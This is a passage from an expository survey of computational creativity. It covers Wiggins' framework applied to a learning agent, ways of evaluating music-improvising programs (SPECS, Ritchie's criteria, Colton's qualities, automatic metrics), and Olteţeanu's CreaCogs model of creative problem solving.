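v_π(s) = E_π[G_t | s_t = s]

Under the starting policy, D is worth 0.1, A is worth 0.01 and B is worth 0. Learning means changing the policy to raise these expected values. Many learning methods keep running estimates of them as a guide.

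### Choosing what counts as a concept

To apply the framework, one first has to decide what the agent is creating. Lahikainen and colleagues list eleven candidates, ranging from single actions to entire learning algorithms. They drop actions because many agents have only a few and would soon exhaust them. They also drop rewards, because it is odd to think of a number as an idea. They work out the mapping in detail for states, transitions and trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

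| | Concept = state | Concept = transition | Concept = trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Every conceivable state | Every triple of state, action and next state in this process | Every finite path in this process |
| N | 1 if the state belongs to this process, otherwise 0 | Probability that the policy chooses the action and it leads to the next state | Product of these probabilities along the path |
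| V | Estimated value of the state | Reward | Estimated value of the last state |
| Q | One step under the policy | The next transition under the policy | The path extended by one step |
| R-transformation | Impossible | A change of policy that alters the conceptual space | A change of policy that alters the conceptual space |
| T-transformation | Any change of policy | Any change of policy | Any change of policy |
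| Aberration | Impossible | A transition too improbable for the space | A path too improbable for the space |

A concept belongs to the conceptual space if its N exceeds a threshold α, and is valued if its V, rescaled to between 0 and 1, exceeds another threshold β.

If concepts are states, the conceptual space is the grid. The agent cannot add cells or leave the grid, so neither R-transformation nor aberration can occur. Lahikainen and colleagues concede that this contradicts Boden, for whom changing the space is the deepest form of creativity. They suggest using the agent's own model of the states as the conceptual space instead, since that model could grow as the agent learns.

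They also leave open how to rescale values, and in the staircase grid, whether the agent counts as uninspired depends on that choice. With β at 0.5 and unscaled values, no cell qualifies, since even D is worth only 0.1. Dividing every value by the largest raises D to 1 and removes the uninspiration, although the agent is no better at finding the reward.

### The grid with transitions as concepts

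Transitions, which are triples of state, action and next state, give more interesting results. The grid has 72 of them (6 × 2 × 6), but only six can happen: A to B, A to D, B to C, B to E, D to E and D to F. With α at 0.2, the conceptual space at first contains the three moves to the right, each with probability 0.9. The three moves down are aberrations. One of them, D to F, earns the reward, so this is productive aberration.

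The agent also shows conceptual uninspiration, because its space contains no valued transition. It does not show generative uninspiration, because it occasionally makes the rewarded move. Here conceptual uninspiration means only that the agent has not yet learned, whereas Wiggins regarded it as a sign of a badly formed system.

Suppose that learning makes the agent more likely to go down, in three stages:

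| Probability of going down | Transitions in the space | Runs that earn the reward | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | The three moves right | 1% | |
| 0.15 | The three moves right | 2.25% | T-transformation only |
| 0.25 | All six moves | 6.25% | T- and R-transformation |
| 0.95 | The three moves down | 90.25% | T- and R-transformation |

Following Wiggins, the paper counts a transformation as creative only if it adds a new valued concept to the space or to what the agent can reach. Only the change from 0.15 to 0.25 meets this condition, because it adds the transition from D to F to the space. The last change takes the agent from rarely succeeding to almost always succeeding, but it adds no new valued transition. The test checks only whether a concept is included, so it misses most of what this agent learns, which is how often to do something it could already do.

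The threshold is also arbitrary. With α at 0.12, the first change would have brought D to F into the space and the second would have altered nothing, so the creative moment would have come one stage earlier in the same history. Lahikainen and colleagues say the influence of the thresholds still needs investigation.

Using trajectories instead brings other problems, although they seem a more natural choice because a path resembles a plan or a game. At the start, going right twice has probability 0.81 and is the only complete path in the space. If the agent goes down first, the probability of the path from A through D to E rises from 0.09 to 0.9, and the path enters the space even though the policy has not changed. Long paths are also improbable simply because of their length. In a larger grid, even sixteen of the agent's most likely moves in a row would have a probability of only about 0.19,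 below the threshold.

Scoring a path by the value of its last state causes another problem when a task ends at its goal. Value counts only future reward, so a path that reaches F scores zero, the same as one that ends at C. Either the evaluation has to include reward already earned, or the process has to continue after F.

### What the mapping assumes

The transition and trajectory mappings define what is acceptable as whatever the agent is likely to do. Lahikainen and colleagues defend this by comparing a policy to Boden's idea of a conceptual space as a style of thinking. But this definition removes the separation of style from technique that led Wiggins to distinguish R from T. Any R-transformation requires a change of policy, so the agent cannot accept something new without also changing how it searches. Wiggins' organist and student would occupy different conceptual spaces because their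 habits differ.

The paper also identifies an inconsistency between Boden's theory and its formal versions. Boden describes a conceptual space as a way of thinking that a social group knows and values, which suggests that everything in it has value. Wiggins and Ritchie judge whether something belongs to the space separately from whether it has value, and Lahikainen and colleagues follow them.

It is also unclear where the framework assesses novelty or surprise, since Wiggins and Ritchie say that the evaluation measures value. The mapping allows rewards to include novelty but does not require it. The agent in the grid would be rewarded as much for its thousandth trip to F as for its first. An agent can therefore become very good at its task without looking for anything new, and the mapping alone is no reason to call the later trips creative.

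### Two creators, and a creator that gets curious

Other researchers have extended the framework to situations Wiggins did not treat in detail. Kantosalo and Toivonen, in *Modes for Creative Human-Computer Collaboration*, describe a person and a program who take turns changing one artefact. Each has a separate U, R, E and T. If x is the program's version, y the person's, and t_c and t_h their respective ways of choosing the next version, the exchange runs

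xᵢ = t_c(yᵢ₋₁), yᵢ₊₁ = t_h(xᵢ)

The aim is an artefact that both accept and both value. The exchange can break down in four ways:

- Universal mismatch: one partner cannot represent what the other has made. A program that handles poems as lists of words cannot process a poem whose shape on the page matters.
- Conceptual mismatch: one partner can represent the artefact but does not accept it as valid, perhaps because the poem is in the wrong metre.
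- Artistic disagreement: one partner does not value it.
- Generative impotence: one partner cannot find any way to continue from it.

A universal mismatch cannot be fixed during the session, so designers have to prevent it. In the other cases, the program can change its own rules, which Kantosalo and Toivonen call symmetric co-creation, or skip its turn, which they call asymmetric. Wiggins kept E fixed when judging a transformation, but here the program may change E to reach agreement. Kantosalo and Toivonen warn that a program that always adapts to the user may become less creative, and they recommend a balance between pleasing and provoking the user.

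Grace and Maher's *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* is about how a creator responds to surprise. In their version, R is a set of learned expectations that gives every concept a likelihood and a confidence in that likelihood. An artefact with a likelihood near 0 and a confidence near 1 is unexpected, while one with a low likelihood and a lower confidence is inexplicable. The system learns from both, but only the unexpected artefact surprises it.

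Surprise then changes the goal of the search. The system identifies the rules that led to the confident wrong prediction and scores other concepts by how strongly they violate the same rules. This score temporarily replaces its general preference for novelty. In Grace and Maher's hypothetical example, a recipe program finds a chicken paprikash that combines a flour-and-fat sauce with curry-like spices. It then tries other odd ingredients, such as chocolate, in flour-and-fat sauces, or bakes curries into pies. These later discoveries count as intentional, unlike the original surprise, which was luck. Grace and Maher based the idea on studies of human designers, whose unexpected discoveries led them to redefine their task and so to make further discoveries. They had not yet built the recipe program, so they had not tested whether the same cycle helps a machine.

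### Exploring or transforming?

If R consists of expectations that shift with each new recipe, R-transformation happens routinely, as Grace and Maher acknowledge, whereas Boden reserved "transformation" for deeper changes. The main objection to the framework is that whether a creator has explored a conceptual space or transformed it depends on choices made by the person describing the creator, as with Schoenberg's break from tonality.

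Whether a learning agent is exploring or transforming its space can depend on what is treated as a concept. In a mapping that Colin and colleagues published in 2016, each policy is a concept, so an agent that learns a better policy is exploring a space of policies. If concepts are transitions, the same agent learning the same policy may be transforming its space. Lahikainen and colleagues later rejected policies as concepts, partly because searching among them seemed to belong to Wiggins' higher level. Both descriptions are consistent, and further observation of the agent would not show which is right.

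The description can also vary with the observer. In *An observer-oriented theory of creativity for the evaluation of creative systems*, Miller and Jhala give each observer a separate set of rules. An observer is likely to find a concept creative if it belongs to the creator's space but not to the observer's own. Once the observer has learned the creator's rules, similar work stops seeming creative.

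The choice of starting time causes the same problem. Espírito Santo and colleagues, who count any change in a learner's hypothesis as transformation, point out that learning may also come before exploration, as preparation, and that in real cases the division between the two is subjective. One can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only if one fixes when exploration starts. Someone who watches the staircase agent from its first run sees it transform its space, while someone who arrives after training sees it follow a fixed policy and go down nearly every time.

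Their definition also depends on how the learner writes its hypothesis. They describe a learner that adds a comment to its hypothesis recording its confidence, and updates the comment after every example. The hypothesis changes each time, so every example counts as transformative, even when the set of artefacts it accepts stays the same. They leave a definition based on the set itself for future work.

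*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* describes a program built on the view that the difference is one of degree. DeLeNoX designs arcade-game spaceships on a grid of 49 by 49 pixels. The constraints, which never change, are that a ship must be in one piece and fill at least half the height and width of the grid. In the exploration phase, the program breeds ships that differ as much as possible from their nearest neighbours. It then trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images, to reduce the new ships to 64 features. The next round of exploration uses these features to measure how much ships differ.

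The experiment ran for six rounds, each producing 1,000 ships, and compared this process with one that kept its original features. The ships in the comparison run stayed much simpler, even though both runs used increasingly complex networks to draw them. The original constraints allowed all the ships that DeLeNoX found, but the earlier search would have been very unlikely to find them. This supports the claim that changing a search's bias can matter as much in practice as removing a prohibition. The evidence that the ships were better is weaker, because the experiment measured diversity with the program's own features and no people judged the designs. In Wiggins' terms, R stayed fixed while T changed. E arguably changed too, because the program also used its measure of difference to judge how interesting the ships were.

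The distinction is still useful despite this objection, because whether a change alters R has a definite answer once someone has fixed the space, the threshold and the starting time. Claims about transformation need to state those choices but often don't. For example, *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents built on language models cannot approach transformational creativity, because ready-made tools follow the current conception of a domain and tools that an agent writes for itself are still samples from a model of human language. No sample can fall outside the space if the space is everything such a model could produce. But Kekulé could also describe his benzene ring in ordinary language, so a sample from a language model could fall outside the space of what chemists accepted before him. The paper also describes testing for transformational creativity as an open problem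 that may be unsolvable.

### Science as a graph

Some researchers still think transformation deserves separate study. Luke and Cronin argue in *Transformation Is All You Need* that work on exploration has had little influence on artificial intelligence because it mostly corresponds to search and optimisation methods the field already understood. In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney make the most precise case that deep changes are especially important, representing a scientific field as a graph.

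Each node in the graph is a constraint on what counts as an intelligible statement in the field. An arrow runs from each constraint to any other it presupposes. Axioms presuppose no other constraints, and all other nodes are rules. In Newtonian physics, for example, the formula for momentum, p = mv, depends on axioms about absolute space and time. Relativity replaced those axioms, so the formula had to become p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²).

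The transformative potential of a node is the number of nodes that depend on it, directly or through a chain:

T(v) = |depends(v)|

According to the theorem, the node with the greatest potential must be an axiom. The rule with the most dependents is not an axiom, so it presupposes some other node, u. The rule and everything that depends on it also depend on u, so u has at least one more dependent than the rule. No rule has that many, so u must be an axiom.

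The proof is correct but relies heavily on its definitions. It assumes that the graph is finite, contains at least one rule and has no cycles, so two principles cannot support each other. It gives every dependent node the same weight, whether the change would overturn that node or barely affect it.

The theorem is also weaker than its title, "Modifying Axioms has the Most Transformative Potential", might suggest. It shows that some axiom ranks first, but not that every axiom outranks every rule. For example, an axiom that nothing depends on has a potential of zero. The proof covers only changes to existing nodes, and the paper leaves additions, removals and changes to the arrows for later work. Yet one of the paper's historical examples describes non-Euclidean geometry as the removal of Euclid's parallel postulate, which says that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside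 it. The accompanying table instead treats the change as an alteration of the postulate, which the theorem does cover.

Someone also has to choose which statements are axioms. Given the other usual axioms of geometry, one can assume the parallel postulate and derive that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, or assume the angle sum and derive the postulate. The resulting graphs describe the same geometry, but the parallel postulate is an axiom in one and a rule in the other. Schapiro, Black and Varshney think their theory may best suit formal fields such as mathematics and computer science, but even there the ranking depends on how someone has arranged the field.

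The objection that transformation is relative to a description therefore still applies to the graph. But once people agree on a description, they can use the graph to compare transformations by degree, which Wiggins' framework doesn't let them do. Changing a rule with two dependents and changing an axiom with two hundred are both transformations, and the theory ranks them by their number of dependents.

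## Three music-improvising programs compared

A description in terms of R, T and E can show how two programs differ, but not which is more creative. In *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, Anna Jordanous (2012) surveyed the field's publications and found that researchers had tested the creativity of only about a third of the systems they presented. She proposed a procedure for such tests and tried it on three programs that improvise music. She also assessed these programs with other people's methods, so her results can be used to compare the methods as well as the programs.

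### How the programs work

GenJam, by Al Biles, plays jazz solos built from a database of short phrases, or licks. In its first version, a human mentor typed "g" for good or "b" for bad while it played, and the program kept the best licks and made new ones from them. A later version needs no mentor because it starts from melodies that people have already judged to sound good. GenJam needs a tune's structure and arrangement before a performance. During the performance, Biles plays the trumpet, and the program replies with reworked versions of his phrases.

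Voyager, by the trombonist George Lewis, plays in a freer, avant-garde style, either alone or with up to two human musicians. It consists of 64 simulated players. Every five to seven seconds it forms some of them into a new group, which may replace the groups already playing or join them. Its settings determine which notes the group uses, how loudly it plays, which of 15 methods it uses to make melodies, and whether it imitates, opposes or ignores the human musicians.

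GAmprovising, Jordanous' own program, contains a population of simulated improvisers, each of which strings together random notes within its own limits on pitch, rhythm and voice. A listener hears two pieces by each improviser and rates how typical they are as improvisations and how enjoyable they are. The program turns these ratings into a score and breeds the next generation from the highest scorers. The listener therefore supplies most of E, as in the first version of GenJam.

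### Fourteen components of creativity

Jordanous' procedure is called SPECS, short for Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems. It has three steps:

1. Define creativity, first in general and then for the domain in question.
2. Derive from that definition the standards that a system has to meet.
3. Test the systems against those standards and report the results.

SPECS lets researchers choose their own definition and tests, provided they state them. For the general definition, Jordanous recommends a set of 14 components, which she derived from the words researchers use when writing about creativity.

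She collected 30 academic papers on creativity, published between 1950 and 2009, and 60 papers on other subjects from the same disciplines and years. With the computational linguist Bill Keller, she then looked for words that were unusually common in the creativity papers, using the log likelihood ratio:

LLR = 2 [o₁ ln(o₁/e₁) + o₂ ln(o₂/e₂)]

Here o₁ and o₂ are the number of times a word occurs in each collection, and e₁ and e₂ are the expected numbers if both collections used it at the same rate. The creativity papers contained about 300,000 words and the others about 700,000. At equal rates, a word that occurred 100 times altogether would occur about 30 times in the creativity papers and 70 times in the others. If the actual counts were 60 and 40, the ratio would be about 38, above Jordanous' cut-off of 10.83. If they were 35 and 65, it would be about 1.2, and Jordanous would discard the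 word. After some further filtering, 694 words remained.

Software then grouped words that occur in similar grammatical contexts in a large sample of British English. On a scale from 0 to 1, "concept" and "idea" had a similarity of 0.24, while "concept" and "chorale" had one of 0.003. Jordanous merged the resulting clusters by hand into the 14 components, so she decided their number and boundaries, although the vocabulary was selected statistically. The method also identifies what researchers often discuss, which need not be what creativity requires. She doesn't present the components as necessary and sufficient conditions, and she acknowledges that some of them conflict with each other, such as independence and social interaction.

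To adapt the components to improvisation, she asked 34 people, nearly all musicians, what creativity in improvisation meant to them. Each component's weight was its share of their comments, after subtracting the negative ones. Social interaction and communication had the largest weight, at 14.9 per cent. Originality and value, the two conditions in psychologists' standard definition of creativity, received only 10.9 per cent together. This may understate their importance, since people don't always mention what they take for granted.

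### What the judges found

Six judges rated the programs, with three judges for each program. All were improvisers who had also studied or worked in programming, and none had answered the questionnaire. Judges spent half an hour with recordings of a program and a paper explaining how it worked. Then, in an interview, they rated it from 0 to 10 on every component. Jordanous attributed GAmprovising to an invented author so that the judges would not know it was hers.

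| Component | Weight | GenJam | Voyager | GAmprovising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction and communication | 14.9% | 8.3 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Intention and emotional involvement | 13.9% | 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Domain competence | 12.5% | 7.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Active involvement and persistence | 7.8% | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Variety, divergence and experimentation | 7.1% | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Dealing with uncertainty | 6.4% | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
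| Originality | 5.8% | 7.0 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Independence and freedom | 5.4% | 7.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Progression and development | 5.4% | 7.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Spontaneity and subconscious processing | 5.4% | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Thinking and evaluation | 5.1% | 7.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Value | 5.1% | 6.7 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Generation of results | 3.7% | 8.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| General intellect | 1.4% | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
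| Unweighted mean | | 7.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

GenJam scored highest on 13 of the 14 components. Voyager led only on spontaneity, by 0.2 points, and this lead disappears with the median rating instead of the mean. The weights make little difference to GenJam's average but widen the gap between Voyager and GAmprovising from 0.7 points to about 1.2, mainly because Voyager interacts with other musicians and GAmprovising does not.

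Some scores follow quite directly from how the programs work. Voyager's 1.0 for progression reflects how it regroups every few seconds without a plan for the whole piece. GAmprovising cannot assess its own music, and one judge said that this ability was "what the system needs, desperately". Jordanous considers such comments more useful than the ranking because they show a programmer what to work on.

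GenJam's lead is large, but the order of the other two is less certain. The three judges' average ratings for GAmprovising were 1.2, 3.6 and 6.0, and the judge whose ratings averaged 6.0 thought it more creative than GenJam. All three judges' ratings were within two points of one another for only six of the 42 combinations of program and component. With so few judges, Jordanous generally could not use statistical tests.

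She also asked 111 people how creative the programs were, after giving them a short description and three 30-second extracts of each. On a scale of 1 to 5, GenJam averaged 3.0, Voyager 2.7 and GAmprovising 2.5. The order is the same, but all three averages round to 3, "quite creative". Several people asked for a definition of creativity, and some admitted rating how much they liked the music.

### Judging only the output

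In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, Ritchie (2007) excludes how a program works from his criteria. People usually judge a composer's creativity from the music, without knowing what went on in the composer's mind, and he wants to judge programs the same way. He also wants to find out which mechanisms lead to creative results, and the inquiry would be circular if the definition of creativity already favoured some of them. Boden disagrees, holding that the process matters for people and computers alike.

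Ritchie's criteria need two ratings of each output, one for typicality (how far it is an example of its genre) and one for value (how good it is). Both ratings run from 0 to 1 and normally come from human judges. Some of the criteria also need the inspiring set, the examples that guided the program's design or that the program works from. Ritchie derives novelty from low typicality and from differences between the output and the inspiring set, so he doesn't ask judges to rate it.

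Ritchie's own symbols include R and T, which already have other meanings here. Instead, let O be the set of outputs and I the inspiring set. O_typ, O_unt and O_good are the outputs that count as typical, untypical and good once someone has chosen thresholds for the ratings, and |O| is the number of outputs in O. Four of his 18 criteria are then:

- Criterion 5, the share of typical outputs that are good: |O_good ∩ O_typ| / |O_typ| > θ
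- Criterion 6, the share of all outputs that are both untypical and good: |O_good ∩ O_unt| / |O| > θ
- Criterion 7, the share of untypical outputs that are good: |O_good ∩ O_unt| / |O_unt| > θ
- Criterion 10a, the share of outputs that do not repeat the inspiring set: 1 − |I ∩ O| / |O| > θ

The program meets a criterion if the share exceeds another chosen threshold, θ.

Suppose a program writes 50 tunes. Thirty are typical, and 18 of those are good. The other 20 are untypical, and five of those are good. Two of the 50 are copies of tunes in the inspiring set. The program's score on criterion 5, the share of typical tunes that are good, is 18/30, or 0.6. Its score on criterion 6, the share of all tunes that are both untypical and good, is 5/50, or 0.1. Its score on criterion 7, the share of untypical tunes that are good, is 5/20, or 0.25. Its score on criterion 10a, the share of all tunes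 that are not in the inspiring set, is 48/50, or 0.96.

Suppose a more cautious program also writes 50 tunes, of which four are untypical and three of those are good. It scores 0.06 on criterion 6 and 0.75 on criterion 7. The first program is ahead on criterion 6 and the cautious one on criterion 7. Ranking them requires deciding whether it matters more that a program often departs from the genre successfully or that its departures seldom fail.

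The thresholds are also a matter of choice. Ritchie describes a test by Haenen and Rauchas of a program that had written 21 melodies. With a quality threshold near the middle of the scale, 16 of the melodies counted as good. Only eight did when the threshold was the average rating judges gave to human composers' melodies. Using human work to set the standard seems sensible, but Ritchie also suggests dropping θ and reporting the shares themselves as a profile of the program.

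Jordanous applied Ritchie's 18 criteria by asking 89 people to rate the typicality and value of nine extracts, three from each program. Seven of the criteria duplicated others in this case. GenJam met seven of the remaining 11, Voyager four and GAmprovising three. GAmprovising came last even though it uses Ritchie's criteria to choose which improvisers to breed from.

These totals deserve little weight. Three extracts are a very small sample for criteria that depend on proportions of a program's output. Ritchie also meant the criteria as a repertoire to choose from, and warned against using them as a checklist. Some criteria reward typical work and others untypical work, so a total mixes different ideas of success. Producing recognisable jazz is an achievement for a program, but Ritchie says that typicality alone is no evidence of creativity.

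### Appearing skilful, appreciative and imaginative

Simon Colton proposed in 2008 that a program must appear skilful, appreciative and imaginative before people will regard it as creative. He left the three terms open to interpretation. Jordanous matched skill to domain competence, appreciation to thinking and evaluation, and imagination to variety, divergence and experimentation. She then reused the judges' ratings for those components, on which GenJam averaged 7.0, Voyager 3.9 and GAmprovising 3.1.

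Under Colton's proposal, a program needs all three qualities, so a high average is not enough. Voyager scored 5.0 for skill and 4.8 for imagination but only 2.0 for appreciation. It comes second on average, but if a program needs at least a middling score on each quality, Voyager and GAmprovising both fail.

Appearances can also be staged. A programmer could store a few thoughtful remarks, such as "the ending felt rushed", and have the program print one after each solo. An audience might take this for appreciation even though the remarks have no effect on what the program plays next. To find out whether the remarks depend on the music, someone would have to read the code, or give the program a solo with a much better ending and see whether the remark changed. Listeners can usually assume that a human musician is responsible for a performance, but they can't assume this of a program, even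 if, as Colton's defenders can reply, people judge human musicians by appearances too.

Jordanous' study shows how easily this assumption fails. It originally included a fourth program, Impro-Visor, which gives advice to people learning to improvise. After the evaluation, she discovered that a human musician had played the examples of its music, with only occasional help from the program, so she withdrew the results. One person in the survey had called the flute improvisation "brilliant", and another had compared the program to a beginner who follows the rules. Two of the three expert judges had ranked it below the other program they heard. Nobody had meant to deceive the evaluators, but their praise and criticism were about a human's playing. The judges had a paper about the program as well as the recordings, so the mistake affects SPECS too, and it would affect Ritchie's criteria in the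 same way.

### How far the methods agree

| Method | What the assessor needs | GenJam | Voyager | GAmprovising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECS | A weighted definition, and judges who study the output and how the program works | 7.0 out of 10 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Opinion survey | A short description, some extracts and willing listeners | 3.0 out of 5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Typicality and value criteria | Two ratings of each output, the inspiring set and several thresholds | 7 of 11 met | 4 | 3 |
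| Skill, appreciation and imagination | Judges' impressions of the three qualities | 7.0 out of 10 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

All four methods ranked the programs in the same order, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems. The scores for Colton's three qualities come from the same judges and interviews as the SPECS scores, so the two sets are not independent. GenJam was also so far ahead that almost any reasonable method would have ranked it first.

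In a second case study the methods disagreed. Jordanous and another judge assessed five systems from a 2011 conference after seeing a seven-minute talk on each. DARCI, which makes images to illustrate adjectives, came first under both SPECS and Ritchie's criteria. A program that makes soundtracks for stories came first in the judges' overall opinions, and a poetry generator came first on Colton's three qualities. No two methods produced the same full ranking, and Ritchie's criteria could not rank two of the systems because there was too little information about their inspiring sets. The results are weak evidence of which system was the most creative, because there were only two judges, the talks were short and the systems worked in different art forms. But they show that the choice of method can decide which system comes first when none is far ahead.

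The methods are most likely to give different results for programs whose output and process differ in quality. A program that picked notes at random and by luck produced excellent, unusual solos would do well on Ritchie's criteria, which do not exclude random generation. SPECS judges who read how it worked would probably mark it down for intention and evaluation. The opposite could happen to a program that responds sensitively to other musicians but plays only dull, conventional phrases. It would get a good deal of credit for social interaction under SPECS with the weights for improvisation, but none under Ritchie's criteria for untypical work.

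### Measuring music without judges

All these methods need people to rate the programs or their music, which is slow and produces the sort of disagreement Jordanous found. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) mentions the need for human involvement as one reason few researchers have adopted SPECS for music. It proposes separate formulas for calculating value, novelty and surprise from the music itself.

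For novelty, software converts each piece into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents how it sounds. One measure is the distance from the generated piece, g, to the nearest piece in the training data, vᵢ:

novelty = minᵢ (1 − cos(g, vᵢ))

This distance measure improves on Ritchie's comparison with the inspiring set. His criterion 10a treats a tune as entirely new even if it differs from an example by only one note, which he acknowledges is a weakness. The distance between two such tunes would normally be close to zero. However, scores are comparable only if the same software produced the vectors.

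The main measure of surprise is information content, which is high when a note or chord, x_t, was unlikely given those before it:

IC(x_t) = −log P(x_t | earlier notes or chords)

In base-2 logarithms, a chord with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one sixteenth carries 4. A listener who hears C, G, A minor, F and G expects C next, so another A minor is surprising. The probabilities come from music the audience is likely to have heard. For listeners born in 2000 and aged 25, Rossignol and colleagues suggest using everything released between 1950 and 2025, along with older classics. The same piece can therefore have different surprise scores for different audiences, which fits Wiggins' view that surprise is a property of the listener.

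Value is the hardest to calculate. One proposed measure divides a piece into T segments and estimates how pleasant (v) and how energetic (a) the emotion in each one is. It then averages their distance from neutral:

value = (1/T) Σ √(v_t² + a_t²)

This measures the strength of emotion, not whether the music is good, so an intensely unpleasant piece would score higher than a gentle lullaby. The estimates are also rough. In one study that Rossignol and colleagues cite, a model accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of energy but only 28 per cent for pleasantness. Rossignol and colleagues accept that value can hardly be measured objectively.

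Rossignol and colleagues have not tested their formulas against human judgements, and the earlier results they cite are mixed. Bjare and colleagues found that the information content computed by one model correlated with listeners' brain responses to songs, which supports its use as a measure of surprise. But when Salamanca and colleagues asked 43 listeners to judge unfinished pieces made with a computer assistant, value and novelty were enough to predict how creative they found a piece. The listeners' ratings of novelty and surprise were statistically indistinguishable. Rossignol and colleagues reply that novelty and surprise may still differ when a computer measures finished pieces, since music can be unlike anything in the training data and yet repeat itself predictably.

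In a larger study, Grötschla and colleagues collected more than 15,000 comparisons between pairs of clips from 12 music generators. They found that Fréchet Audio Distance, a widely used automatic measure of audio quality, matched listeners' preferences only when it was calculated from certain kinds of vector. This is a reason to check any new formula against listeners' preferences before relying on it.

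The formulas could also reverse some of Jordanous' results. GAmprovising chooses its notes at random within limits, and random notes are hard to predict, so it would probably score higher than GenJam on surprise. Jordanous' judges rated GAmprovising last overall, and one of them dismissed its music as worthless randomness. The formulas might or might not agree with the judges, depending on how heavily value was weighted. Rossignol and colleagues do not set weights, and they point out that learning them from human ratings would bring back the subjectivity they are trying to avoid.

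## CreaCogs: a model of how people solve problems creatively

Most of the programs described so far make music or pictures by whatever method worked for their programmers. The cognitive scientist Ana-Maria Olteţeanu wanted programs that solve problems roughly the way people do. In *Cognition and the Creative Machine* (2020), she complains that most creative programs imitate the results of human creativity without accounting for the mental processes behind them, and cannot take the tests that psychologists give people. She designed her framework, CreaCogs, to cover several kinds of creative thinking with one way of organising knowledge and a few processes for moving through it.

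Olteţeanu starts from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's classical 1972 definition of problem solving in artificial intelligence as a search for a known goal using a fixed set of moves. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one rod to another, fits this definition, but Kekulé's search for the structure of benzene does not, because nobody could have listed his moves in advance. She calls problem solving creative when it produces new ways of looking at a problem, or new rules of thumb, instead of applying known ones.

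### Ideas from psychology

An association is a link in memory through which one idea brings another to mind. In 1962 the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick defined creativity as forming associated elements into new combinations that are useful or meet some requirement. For most people, "fish" brings "water" to mind much more easily than "gold". Mednick thought that unusual associations come to creative people almost as easily as usual ones. *A Spiking Neuron Model of Word Associations for the Remote Associates Test* describes this as a flat hierarchy of associations.

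Functional fixedness is the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In Olteţeanu's example, matchsticks spell out the false equation IV = III − I, and the solver has to make it true by moving one match. Many people move matches between the numerals, because they have learned that solving equations means changing quantities. The solution is to move a match from the equals sign to the minus sign, which gives IV − III = I.

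Insight is the sudden arrival of a solution, often with a feeling of "aha!". In *An Insight into Language*, Bower, Burton and colleagues (2019) gave students word puzzles with three clues. The students reported stronger insight when their answers fitted more of the clues, and weaker insight the longer they took. They seemed to have some idea of how well they were doing, so a solution that feels sudden may come from gradual progress. This gives reason to doubt psychologists' long-standing assumption that insight follows an impasse, during which the solver makes no progress.

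Re-representation means coming to see a thing as something else. In the duck-rabbit drawing, the lines that form the duck's beak also form the rabbit's ears. Olteţeanu, Schöttner and Bahety (2019), in *Towards a Multi-level Exploration of Human and Computational Re-representation*, argue that people do something similar when they use a shoe as a hammer or suddenly see a whole problem differently.

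### Three levels of knowledge

*Principles of Creative Problem Solving in AI Systems*, Chen and Ye's (2021) review of Olteţeanu's book, summarises the three levels at which CreaCogs organises knowledge. The lowest level contains features, such as shapes and materials. The middle level contains concepts, such as "cup". Each concept is a set of links to features, and its name is also a feature. The highest level contains problem templates, which are remembered arrangements of several concepts together with their affordances, the actions they make possible. Standing on a chair to reach something high is a simple template.

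Olteţeanu describes upward, downward and sideways searches through this structure. A problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945 shows why a solver might need to move between levels. The task is to hang a pendulum from the ceiling of a room that contains nails and string but no hammer. In terms of the framework, the solution goes roughly like this:

1. The solver recalls a template for hanging things, with a nail in the ceiling and a string tied to the nail.
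2. Getting the nail into the ceiling calls for another template, hammering, which needs a hammer.
3. Since there is no hammer, the solver goes down from the concept to the features that matter for driving a nail, such as being hard, heavy and easy to swing.
4. The solver looks for other objects with these features and finds that the pendulum has them.
5. The hammer's affordance, driving nails, transfers to the pendulum.
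6. The pendulum takes the hammer's place in the template. The solver drives in the nail, ties the string to it and hangs up the pendulum.

The pendulum is easy to overlook because the problem introduces it as the thing to hang. Some people instead suggest hammering with the top of the staircase, or wrapping folded plastic glasses in a sock to make them harder.

Seeing an object in one new role can also make another role harder to see. In the two-strings problem, a person has to tie together two strings that hang so far apart that they can't reach one while holding the other. The solution is to tie a heavy object, such as a pair of pliers, to one string and set it swinging. Olteţeanu and colleagues suggest that someone already thinking of the pliers as a hammer, for nailing a string to the ceiling, may have trouble thinking of them as a weight.

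If re-representation is one ability that works at several levels, people who are good at it in one task should be good at it in others. Earlier studies found that people who switched easily between the two readings of an ambiguous figure also did better at listing unusual uses for objects (a correlation of 0.28) and at saying what an abstract pattern might be (0.42). Olteţeanu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the uses and patterns tasks. But both tasks ask for as many answers as possible, so people who produce ideas quickly would tend to do well on both, even if the tasks didn't share a process of re-representation.

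When the book appeared, Olteţeanu had not yet built a program that solved problems like Duncker's; her programs deal with simpler tasks. For her thesis, *A Cognitive Systems Framework for Creative Problem Solving* (2016), she asked people to think aloud while solving such problems and compared what they said with the framework.

### OROC and the uses of a cup

*Object Replacement and Object Composition in a Creative Cognitive System* (2016), by Olteţeanu and Zoe Falomir, describes OROC, a program that finds substitutes for household objects. Its database records each object's material, shape, size, affordances and other properties. To replace a cup, OROC looks for objects with a similar material and shape and proposes a bowl, a vase or a bucket. It can also suggest combining objects to make a missing one.

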